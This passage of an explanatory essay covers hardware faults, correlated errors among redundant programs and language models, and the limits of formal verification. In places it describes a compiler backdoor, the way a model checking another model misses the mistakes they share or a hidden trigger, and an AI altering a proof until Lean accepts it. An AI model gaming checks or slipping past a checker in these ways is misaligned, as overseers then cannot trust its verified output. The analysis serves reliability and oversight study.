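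If three or more bits flip in one word, the code may still change it to the wrong value, which is one reason Rowhammer attacks sometimes succeed against error-correcting memory. The code also covers only errors that occur between writing a word and reading it back. If the processor calculates 2 + 2 = 5, the memory will store the 5 with valid check bits, so the code can't detect the mistake.

### Processors that miscalculate

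In 2021 two large data-centre operators reported that this happens more often than most programmers had long assumed. *Cores that don't count*, by Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google, describes "mercurial" processor cores that pass their factory tests but later give wrong results for certain operations, usually with no error message. The team found a few such cores per several thousand machines.

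One of Google's faulty cores made a consistent mistake when encrypting data. It could still decrypt its own output, because a second mistake during decryption undid the first, but any other machine that tried to decrypt it got gibberish. A programmer who tested the encryption by reversing it on the same core would have found nothing wrong.

Engineers at Facebook, now Meta, traced a case of missing files to a single processor core. A program that decompressed files first calculated how large each one should be, and for certain inputs this core returned zero, so the program skipped the file. The engineers reduced the fault to one line of arithmetic. When the core calculated the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53, it returned 0 instead of 156. Many other calculations on the same core were correct. Meta's tests across hundreds of thousands of machines found hundreds of processors with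 similar faults.

Later work suggests that these were not isolated cases. A 2023 study of more than a million processors at Alibaba found such faults in 3.61 of every 10,000. When Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 graphics processors, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed six to silent data corruption, though neither study's figures include faults that went undetected.

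The obvious remedy is to run each calculation on two cores and compare the results. Chips for safety functions in cars often do this, but it roughly doubles the cost of computing, so data centres mostly rely on periodic tests and on software that checks its own results.

### Quantum computers and the threshold theorem

Quantum computers depend on error correction more than any other kind of computer. Their basic units, qubits, are so easily disturbed that operations on good hardware fail roughly once in a thousand tries, while the most useful known algorithms need billions of operations. Quantum computers can't use voting, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state. Quantum states also vary continuously, like signals in an analog circuit, so many scientists expected small errors to build up with no way to correct them.

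Quantum error correction works because any disturbance of one qubit is a combination of four cases: no error, a flipped bit, a flipped phase, or both flips. A code that corrects these flips therefore corrects any disturbance of that qubit. As in a Hamming code, the machine measures only checks on groups of qubits, which reveal the error without revealing the data.

Correction is itself a quantum computation and adds errors of its own. Aharonov and Ben-Or, in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation with Constant Error Rate*, proved that it can still come out ahead. They replace each qubit with an encoded block and each operation with a procedure designed so that a single fault spreads to only a few qubits in a block. For a code that repairs one fault, an encoded operation fails only when two or more faults occur, with probability of about cp², where c depends on the size of the procedure. This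 is an improvement if p is below 1/c. The next step is to encode the encoded circuit again in the same way. After r levels the error rate is

p_r = p_th (p / p_th)^(2^r), where p_th = 1/c

If the threshold is 1% and the hardware fails 0.1% of the time, successive levels of error correction give error rates of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸. With hardware that fails 2% of the time, the first two levels raise the error rate to 4% and then 16%. Below the threshold, the number of qubits grows far more slowly than the error rate falls, so a computation of any length becomes possible with moderate overhead.

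Aharonov and Ben-Or calculated a threshold of about one error in a million, far lower than any laboratory could achieve. Kempe, Regev and colleagues (2008) reported in *Upper Bounds on the Noise Threshold for Fault-tolerant Quantum Computing* that a decade of work on better designs had raised the best proven threshold to about 0.1%, and that numerical calculations suggested more than 1% was tolerable. They also showed that with gates acting on two qubits, noise above 35.7% makes long computations useless whatever the design.

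Google's quantum team reported in 2024 that its hardware was operating below the threshold. The team stored one encoded qubit in square grids of three sizes, known as distance 3, 5 and 7. Each step up in distance divided the error rate by 2.14, a number called the suppression factor. The largest grid used 101 qubits, had an error rate of 0.143% per cycle of correction, and kept its state 2.4 times as long as the best single qubit on the chip. With a suppression factor of 2.14, reaching one error per million cycles would take a distance of 27 and 1,457 physical qubits per encoded qubit. In late 2025 a Harvard-led group using neutral atoms instead of superconducting circuits also reported operating below the threshold, with a factor of about 2.1.

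The theorem holds only if faults are independent or any correlation between them fades exponentially with distance and time. Google's team also tested a simpler code, which corrects only one kind of flip, at code distances up to 29. The error rate fell steeply as the code distance grew, then leveled off at about 10⁻¹⁰ per cycle. It leveled off because bursts of errors hit many qubits together about once an hour. The team did not yet know what caused the bursts.

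### When parts fail together

Von Neumann assumed for simplicity that components fail independently, though he called dependent failures a good deal more realistic. He warned that if the wires were not shuffled, a machine might in effect store its errors and repeat them.

Even a little dependence between parts can make a redundant system much less reliable. If three parts each fail 1% of the time, and one failure in ten has a cause that affects all three at once, the majority vote fails 0.12% of the time. That is about four times the 0.03% expected if the failures were independent. If the parts instead fail only 0.01% of the time, with one failure in ten still shared, the vote fails more than 300 times as often as the independent formula predicts. Shared causes account for more of the remaining risk as the parts improve.

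For physical parts, engineers can at least look for shared causes of failure, such as a common power supply. Redundancy is harder in software because every copy of a program has the same bugs. In the 1970s researchers proposed *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the same program from the same specification and a vote among the versions decides the output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

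Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

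Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, when we would expect about 126 if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from California failed on every one of those inputs too.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the experimenters believed that none of these came from a flaw in the specification. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people working separately make mistakes in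 the same places.

Proponents of the method objected, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing the work. The original conclusion concerned only one small program. It was that voting may improve reliability less than the formula for independent failures predicts, not that voting is useless. Testing cannot easily settle how much less in a particular case. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no experiment can establish independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

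In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used 23 models in five agent systems and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with a prediction of 115. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. To find the smallest circle around three points, they drew the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes too big. Using a different language or a different company's agent did not reliably prevent this.

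Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 across all 17,296 possible trios. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. When two members of a trio shared a mistake, they outvoted the third. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with twelve models on 224 programming problems. Votes among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, the share fell below 30%.

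### Language models that share mistakes

Developers train language models on overlapping text with similar methods, so one would expect the models to share mistakes outside programming too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on two public collections of multiple-choice answers, one with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the other with 349 models and about 12,000 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both had picked the same wrong answer among the questions both got wrong.

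| Collection | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|
| Helm (71 models) | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace (349 models) | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, as expected. It was more surprising that more accurate models did too, even after controlling for company and underlying design. If that continues, the best models available for checking one another will also be the most alike.

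The random baseline exaggerates the effect somewhat, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would also agree on those more than a third of the time. Errors in the answer keys exaggerate it a little more. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models had chosen the same "wrong" answer. For six of them, the key was mistaken or several options were correct, though the paper notes that such cases are exceptional.

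Newer models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models miss a question, they choose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority did not always choose it.

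A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) helps explain why more voters add so little. If N models are each right with probability p, and the average correlation between any two is ρ, the variance of the share of correct votes is

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N correlated voters are therefore equivalent to about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.3, fifteen models are equivalent to about three independent ones, and adding more can't raise that above 3.3. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the error that remains with unlimited voters. Under its assumptions, if each voter is wrong 10% of the time and the underlying correlation is 0.5, the majority is still wrong 3.5% of the time.

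Choosing models for their differences helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups selected this way gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, on a very hard test where the selected groups also left more questions unanswered.

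This limits what a developer can conclude when one model approves another's work. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time, and a second model approves 95% of its correct answers. If the second also approves 10% of the wrong ones, about 1.2% of approved answers are wrong. If it instead shares half of the first model's mistakes and approves only those, the figure is 5.5%. Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated less accurate models, because it marked mistakes it shared with them as correct, and it underrated more accurate ones. To learn how much a checking model adds, a developer should measure how often it misses the first model's errors on questions with known answers, instead of multiplying the two error rates.

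Such measurements provide little evidence about rare or deliberately chosen inputs. If both models were copies of Filan's hypothetical RSA-2048 system, the checker would start misbehaving at the same moment as the system it was checking, because both would be reading the text that contained the factors.

Disagreement between redundant programs is more useful than agreement, provided the system can respond safely. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railway software that ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever their results differed. A developer can similarly run two models and have the system stop and call a person when they disagree, which catches the mistakes the models don't share. Catching shared mistakes requires a check that fails for different reasons, such as a proof checker. A proof checker can have bugs too, but they are unlikely to be the ones that made so many coding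 agents draw the wrong circle.

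## What verification adds, and what a proof leaves out

Tests give evidence about the inputs somebody tried, while a proof can cover every input, including the ones an attacker would choose. *Formal verification* means proving that a component meets its *specification*, an exact statement of what it must do. A program usually checks each step of the proof. Chip makers had a strong reason to adopt formal verification after Intel shipped a processor with five wrong entries in a table.

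### The Pentium's missing table entries

Intel's Pentium, released in 1993, did long division in base 4, with quotient digits from −2 to 2. If one digit was slightly too large, a later negative digit could correct for it. The processor could therefore pick each digit from a lookup table, using only the first few bits of the divisor and the remainder.

The method tolerates only so much error. Let r be the remainder so far, divided by the divisor. Each step picks a digit q and computes

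r′ = 4(r − q)

This works as long as r stays between −8/3 and 8/3. If r is 1.5, q can be either 1 or 2, because the next r is then 2 or −2, both in range. If r is 2.6, q has to be 2, which makes the next r 2.4. Five entries in the Pentium's table held 0 when they should have held 2. With q = 0, r would go from 2.6 to 10.4, and no later digits can correct the error.

Only about one in 9 billion values triggered the error, according to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), so a million random divisions would have had roughly a 0.01% chance of finding it. Intel's own tests found it in May 1994, but the company considered it trivial. That October a number theorist, Thomas Nicely, noticed that three Pentiums gave the wrong answer for 1/824633702441. After weeks of bad publicity, Intel agreed to replace everyone's faulty chips, at a cost of $475 million. Intel blamed a faulty script for the five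 missing entries. Later examination of the chip under a microscope found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, and pointed to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition.

Harrison, in *Floating-point verification*, calls this a "salutary lesson" that made Intel particularly interested in formal verification. His team at Intel then verified methods for division, square roots and functions such as sine on a later processor, the Itanium. Arithmetic suits formal verification because an international standard already specifies it almost completely. Unexpectedly, one proof also showed that a key theorem assumed more than it needed to, which led to more efficient division.

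The proofs are divided into the same layers as the machine. In the slides *Formal verification of floating point arithmetic at Intel*, the proof for sine assumes that a more basic operation, which multiplies and adds in one step, is correct. The slides describe proving such assumptions as "someone else's job", and that separate proof has to start from the description of the gates.

### How CompCert's proof works

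Correct arithmetic does not help if the compiler turns a program into the wrong instructions. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes CompCert, a C compiler that comes with a machine-checked proof. Leroy wanted the proof because a compiler bug can invalidate anything people have proved about the source code.

The proof needs a formal meaning, or *semantics*, for both the C source and the assembly code. A semantics defines exactly what each instruction does to the state of the program. A program's *behaviour* is then the sequence of inputs and outputs it produces, together with whether it finishes, runs forever, or "goes wrong" by doing something undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. For a source program S and compiled code C, the theorem is:

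If S cannot go wrong, then every behaviour of C is also a behaviour of S.

The two sets of behaviours need not be equal, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which parts of an expression are evaluated. The compiler may also remove a crash, for instance by deleting a division by zero whose result the program never uses. The theorem applies only if S cannot go wrong.

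The version of CompCert that Leroy describes has 14 passes and eight intermediate languages, each with its own semantics. Each pass is separately proved to preserve behaviour, so the whole chain preserves it too, much as a circuit obeys the static discipline if all its gates do.

The proof for a pass is usually a *simulation*. Leroy defines a relation between states of the original program and states of the program the pass produces. He then shows that the relation holds at the start, and that whenever the original program takes a step, the new program can take steps that produce the same outputs and restore the relation. By induction, the two programs produce the same outputs however long they run.

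Suppose the payroll program has these three lines:

1. total = wages + bonus
2. net = total − tax
3. return net

One pass assigns variables to the processor's registers. It might put wages, total and net in R1, bonus in R2, and tax in R3:

1. R1 = R1 + R2
2. R1 = R1 − R3
3. return R1

The relation can't require every variable to equal its register, because after line 1 the register R1 holds the total instead of the wages. Leroy requires them to match only for *live* variables, the ones whose current values the program may still use.

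| About to run | Live variables | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| line 1 | wages = 3,000, bonus = 200, tax = 700 | R1 = 3,000, R2 = 200, R3 = 700 |
| line 2 | total = 3,200, tax = 700 | R1 = 3,200, R3 = 700 |
| line 3 | net = 2,500 | R1 = 2,500 |

The proof works for any numbers. If the relation holds before line 1, both programs add the same two values and store the same sum. The relation can then fail only if the sum overwrites a value the program still needs. If the compiler had put the total in R3, the sum would have overwritten the tax, and line 2 would have computed 3,200 − 3,200 = 0. The proof therefore needs a guarantee that two variables never share a register while the program still needs both values.

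Finding a good assignment is hard, and the methods for doing it are difficult to prove correct. CompCert uses unverified code to search for one and a small verified program to check the result. If the check fails, CompCert stops instead of producing bad code.

The whole development took about three person-years and 42,000 lines. The compiler makes up 14% of those lines and the correctness proof 76%. On a small set of benchmarks, the compiled programs ran about 12% slower than those from GCC, a widely used free compiler, at its second optimisation level.

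### Testing a verified compiler

If a compiler has been proved correct, testers should find no mistakes in the parts that the proof covers. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program must have only one correct result, which is difficult because the C standard of the time listed 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of choice left to the compiler. Csmith's programs avoid all of these or make sure that the choice doesn't affect the result. Each program ends by printing a number computed from its variables. The team compiled the same program with several compilers, and if the numbers differed, at least one compiler had a bug.

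Over three years, researchers reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC produced code that evaluated 1 > 255 as true.

The team decided which compiler was wrong by majority vote. They knew of Knight and Leveson's finding that separately written programs share mistakes, but they never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output. They suggest this is because most of the bugs were in passes that work on a compiler's internal version of the program, which differs a lot from one compiler to another.

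Csmith also found faults in CompCert. Six of them silently produced wrong code, and all six were in the front end, which the proof didn't cover at the time. Two more came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the 16-bit limit on one instruction field. The proof was valid for the processor as described, but CompCert generated numbers too large for the real field, and the assembler, which turns assembly code into machine code, rejected them.

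Yang and colleagues found none of the kinds of bugs in CompCert's verified middle passes that they had found in every other compiler they tested. After about six years of processor time, as of early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors. Passing this test had become weaker evidence by 2019, because running a million Csmith programs overnight might reveal no bugs in LLVM, a mainstream compiler with no such proof. LLVM's developers had fixed the mistakes that programs of this kind reveal.

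### What the proof itself depends on

The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a proof or check to be reliable. Leroy lists four parts of CompCert's: the formal semantics of the source and target languages, the unverified pieces such as the parser and assembler, the tools that turn the verified compiler into a running program, and the proof assistant that checked the proof. Leroy worried most about the semantics and least about the proof assistant. Sandrine Blazy, who worked on CompCert, writes in a piece for ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, that the team tried to validate its C semantics by writing it in several styles, proving the versions equivalent, and running tests.

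A compiler can add a back door to a program whose source code is correct. *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, published in 1984, describes a C compiler with two hidden additions. The first inserted a secret password when the compiler built the Unix login program. The second inserted both additions when the compiler built a new copy of itself. Thompson could then delete them from the compiler's source code. Anyone who read that source, or proved it correct, would find nothing wrong, but every compiler built from it with the altered compiler would still have the back door.

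David A. Wheeler later developed a defence that requires a second compiler. An engineer compiles the clean source with the second compiler, uses the result to compile the source again, and compares the final program, bit by bit, with what the suspect compiler produces from the same source. Any difference is a warning. An attacker would have to put a matching back door in both compilers to escape detection.

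A proof assistant can keep its trusted base small because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A person, a search program or an AI proposes the steps, and a small program called the *kernel* accepts the theorem only if each step follows from the rules of logic, so nobody has to trust whoever proposed the steps. CompCert handles register assignment in the same way.

Lean is the proof assistant behind most of the AI-written proofs of 2026. Leonardo de Moura wrote the first version in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct, according to Computational Complexity (2026). In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a simple rule for halving or tripling whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel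 failed to check part of a certain kind of definition, so a person could use such a definition to prove anything. The fix took an hour once someone isolated the problem.

The false proof also passed nanoda, an independently written checker. The copy used was slightly outdated and had an unrelated bug that had been fixed only the week before. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argued that this was typical, and said he knew of no case where a second checker had caught an error that the kernel missed. Two days later, however, de Moura reported that researchers had used an OpenAI model to look for more mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda caught all the ones they found.

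In October, de Moura announced a kernel called con-leche in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Anthropic's Claude models wrote the kernel and proved it consistent under the supervision of the computer scientist Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that con-leche cannot accept a contradiction unless ordinary set theory contains one. Lean's official kernel checked this proof, and a compiler still has to turn con-leche into a running program, so Thompson's problem remains. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and to prove that the translation follows the same method. A user can run both versions, and de Moura thinks the two languages' compilers are very unlikely to have the same bug.

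The tools around a kernel can mislead too. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) showed a very short nonsense proof with Lean's check marks beside it. The kernel's logic was sound, and the fault was in a function that cuts up text.

### Theorems that few people can follow

In November 2026 Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) recounts how mathematicians rushed to check it with the proof checker con-leche. They could rely on the result before anyone had followed the whole argument, because they only needed to know that the checker was sound and that the theorem in the file was the Riemann hypothesis. The statement takes a few lines and uses definitions from Mathlib, a library that experts have reviewed.

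Mathematicians had relied on Lean like this before. Peter Scholze, a leading number theorist, still had doubts about one of his own theorems and asked for a formal check. A team led by Johan Commelin completed the check with only minor corrections. According to slides from Lean (2026), they did so without fully understanding the proof.

Getting the statement right is often the hard part of verification. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. An expert would spot this at once, but the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalised in 2026, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. When the post was written, its author had not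 met anyone who claimed to have checked all the relevant definitions carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem from them.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October shows why readers have to look at the statement that was checked. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but for about 38 results the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume that the main theorem was checked.

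A valid Lean proof is also only weak evidence that the written proof it came from is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not match the written argument. An AI that translates a proof into Lean can change the argument until it passes Lean's checks. The theorem still holds if its formal statement is right, but someone who wants to understand or build on the written proof cannot assume that each step in it is correct.

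Software specifications raise the same problem. In *Lean* (May 2026), de Moura presented an AI-written version of zlib, a widely used compression library, with a proof that decompressing compressed data returns the original. The theorem has an explicit operating range, data smaller than 1 gibibyte. It does not guarantee that compression makes the data smaller. A compressor and decompressor that both copied their input unchanged would satisfy a theorem of this form.

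### Timing, and the machine underneath

The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, disclosed in January 2018, exploited differences in timing, which the processor's contract did not cover. To save time, a processor guesses what a program will do next and starts on it early. If the guess is wrong, the processor throws away the results and leaves the registers and memory exactly as the instruction set requires. But data it fetched in the meantime may remain in the cache, a small, fast memory, which makes fetching that data again faster.

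One version of Spectre attacks a program that checks whether a position lies inside a table before reading the table there. The attacker supplies valid positions until the processor predicts that the check will pass, then supplies a position far outside the table. Before the check finishes, the processor reads a secret byte and uses it to choose one of 256 places in memory to fetch from. The processor then discards its work, but the attacker can time an access to each place, and the fastest access reveals the byte. Meltdown used the same kind of timing to read the operating system's memory on chips that briefly used forbidden data before blocking access to it.

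Neither attack was a leak in the strict sense, because the contract doesn't cover timing. Programmers had relied on secrecy that the contract didn't guarantee. CompCert's theorem would not have helped, because it covers a program's inputs and outputs but not its running time.

Researchers can add timing to the contract and prove that a compiler respects it. In 2020 Gilles Barthe, Sandrine Blazy and colleagues proved that a modified CompCert preserves *constant time*, the property that secrets do not affect which instructions run or which memory addresses the program uses. Their model leaves out speculative execution, so the proof does not rule out Spectre.

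A fault below the program can also break an existing contract. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the problem to three separate bugs. The most widespread bug sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Another involved the compiler for Google's TPU chips.

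At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then picks at random from the most likely ones. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find those candidates. This method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens. For some batch sizes and model configurations, a compiler bug made the method drop the most likely token. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the cause.

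Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically. Anthropic switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of speed.

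None of this changed the models' weights. If someone had proved a theorem about the function those weights define, as researchers now try to do for small networks, the theorem would have stayed true while users got worse answers.

### Can anyone prove that a program works?

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made an early case that program verification has limits. They argued that mathematicians believe theorems because of a social process rather than formal derivations. Other people read a proof, explain it to colleagues, simplify it, and use the result in their own work, which tends to expose mistakes. They argued that nobody would do this for proofs about programs, which are long and tedious. They added that real programs have long, messy specifications and change all the time, so each proof would soon be out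 of date.

Machine checking addresses much of this. A kernel applies the same checks to line 40,000 as to line 1, and Leroy, citing the mathematician Thomas Hales, considers machine-checked proofs orders of magnitude more trustworthy than carefully hand-checked ones. The record since then mostly supports Leroy, at least for the steps of a proof. But people still have to read the definitions and the statement, and the unchecked definitions behind Axiom's theorem suggest that human readers may not keep up. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, are enthusiastic about large-scale formalisation, but warn that a rushed effort would more likely do lasting damage than simply waste resources.

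The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof concerns an abstract object, such as an algorithm or a model of a processor, but a running program is a physical process, so only observation can show that a particular machine behaves as its model does. Fetzer concluded that no proof can guarantee what a machine will do. The article caused an uproar, and ten researchers, including Nancy Leveson, protested to the journal that published it.

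The best reply is to accept Fetzer's premise. A proof about a program shows that the program meets its specification if the machine follows the model. Avra Cohn, who had helped verify a British microprocessor called Viper, wrote in 1989 that one can prove things about a description of a chip, but not about the chip itself or what its designers wanted. Engineers in every field accept this limit when they apply mathematics to physical things.

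Fetzer was right that the condition can fail. Rowhammer flips bits that every theorem about C assumes will not change, and the PowerPC model had the wrong width for a field. Still, the proof greatly reduces what people must establish by observation. CompCert's users would otherwise have to test the compiler on an endless variety of programs. They can instead concentrate on the few hundred lines that describe the processor, the unverified parts, and whether the hardware works, which are far more manageable to test. Csmith found all of CompCert's wrong-code faults in those places.

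For a trained network, the greater difficulty is writing the specification. Leroy could state in one line what a correct compiler does, because C and assembly code both have meanings that people can write down. Filan wanted to know whether a network might cause a catastrophe on an input nobody had tried. That question calls for a proof, but nobody has written a definition of "catastrophe" that a proof checker could use.

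## Trusting what has been tested but not derived

Engineers rely on many things that nobody has proved correct or derived from the level below. Metallurgists can explain why one aluminium alloy is stronger than another, but they cannot calculate a particular batch's strength from its atoms accurately enough to certify an aircraft. They therefore break samples and use statistics to estimate the batch's strength.

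### Certifying metal from samples

Sheets of the same alloy vary in strength, so designers need a value that nearly every sheet will exceed. The US regulation *Material strength properties and material design values* (eCFR) sets the standard according to what would happen if a part broke. If the whole component would fail, designers need 95% confidence that at least 99% of the metal is as strong as the design value, which engineers call an *A-basis* value. If other parts would safely take over the load, designers need the same confidence for only 90% of the metal, and engineers call the result a *B-basis* value.

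The 99% is a share of the metal, and the 95% allows for bad luck in choosing samples. Suppose a laboratory breaks n samples and uses the weakest result as its A-basis value. That value is too high only if every sample came from the strongest 99% of the metal, which has probability 0.99ⁿ. With 299 samples, this probability falls just below 5%, whatever the distribution of strengths. *Statistical Analysis for Static Design Allowable Properties* (Rubadue, 2015) gives 299 as the minimum for this method in MMPDS, the standard US handbook of aerospace metals. If the data fit certain standard curves, 100 tests are enough, but the samples must come from at least ten separate batches of molten metal, because results often differ significantly between producers.

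This calculation doesn't refer to atoms, but it does assume that the next sheet comes from the same population as the samples. In its draft policy *Use of Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS) Handbook*, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, accepts the handbook's values for conventional alloys without further evidence because the alloys' makers follow well-understood, controlled processes. The strength of 3D-printed metal can differ between two machines of the same model, so a manufacturer has to show that its own machines produce equivalent metal, and it may have to test again if it later changes an important process setting.

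### Safety factors and fatigue curves

Designers also allow for loads larger than they expect. They estimate the *limit load*, the largest load the aircraft should meet in service, and US rules generally require the structure to withstand 1.5 times as much. Nobody derived the 1.5; *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft* reports that the US Air Corps adopted it in 1930, partly because aircraft that already had roughly that margin were flying safely. A China Airlines 747 survived loads of up to 5g when it fell 30,000 feet in 1985, but a BOAC 707 broke up in 1966 when it met turbulence far beyond its design limit near Gotemba, Japan.

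Zipay and colleagues warn that many engineers misunderstand what the factor is for. It covers unexpectedly high loads, the bending they cause, and parts at the thin end of their permitted range. It doesn't cover mistakes in the analysis, missing fasteners, or variation in the metal, which the A-basis and B-basis values account for.

Together, the two margins can put the stress at limit load far below an alloy's average strength. If the strength is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5% of the average, the A-basis value is about 88% of the average. Dividing by 1.5 puts the stress at limit load at 59% of the average, more than eight standard deviations below it. For electronic noise, eight standard deviations gave an error probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. A similar figure would not be justified for the metal, because a few hundred samples reveal almost nothing about strengths that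 far below the average, and Rubadue notes that the strengths of materials are not normally distributed.

Metal can also break under a load far below its strength if the load comes and goes often enough. To measure this *fatigue*, engineers load samples repeatedly at different stresses and count the cycles until each one breaks. Over much of the range, the results roughly follow a curve of the form

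N = C / Sᵐ

where N is the number of cycles, S is the stress, and C and m come from fitting the data. If m is 5, a 15% increase in stress halves the life. Even similar samples at the same stress can have very different lives, so designers divide the measured life by a *scatter factor*. The result is a safe life, which TU Delft's *Design philosophies* (2018) describes as the number of flights, landings or hours during which strength is unlikely to fall below the design value.

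### Steam engines and the Comet

Thomas Newcomen's first successful steam engine began pumping water from a mine in 1712. For the next century, builders improved steam engines by trial and measurement. Around 1770 the engineer John Smeaton built a small test engine, varied one thing at a time, and used what he learned to build more efficient full-sized ones. A mine owner could easily measure how much water an engine pumped for each bushel of coal.

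These engines used steam at close to atmospheric pressure, so when a part failed, the pump usually stopped and someone repaired it. High-pressure steam, which came into use around 1800, was more dangerous. In 1803 one of Richard Trevithick's boilers exploded at Greenwich and killed several people. Trevithick then added a second safety valve and a lead plug that melted if the boiler ran dry. Engineers had little warning of this kind of failure from the record of the low-pressure engines.

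The de Havilland Comet, which entered service in May 1952, was the first jet airliner. Its cabin was pressurised on every flight, and engineers then knew little about how this would fatigue the metal. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* reports that de Havilland tested a prototype cabin to twice normal pressure, although the rules required only 1.33 times. In 1953, when regulators began to require more fatigue testing, the company used the same prototype, which lasted 16,000 pressure cycles before cracking at the corner of a window. The planned life was 10,000 flights, so the cabin seemed safe.

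| Comet cabin | Previously taken to twice normal pressure? | Pressure cycles before failure |
|---|---|---|
| Test prototype | yes | 16,000 |
| Crashed near Elba, January 1954 | no | 1,290 |
| Crashed near Naples, April 1954 | no | 900 |
| Failed in a water tank during the investigation | no | 3,060 |

The test at double pressure had made the prototype unrepresentative. Stress concentrates at the corners of squarish windows, and the overload there permanently changed the metal and made it more resistant to fatigue. No production Comet had been accidentally strengthened this way. De Havilland had calculated only an average stress near the corners, which was less than half the metal's strength. The company thought a more detailed calculation would be no more accurate, and preferred to rely on tests.

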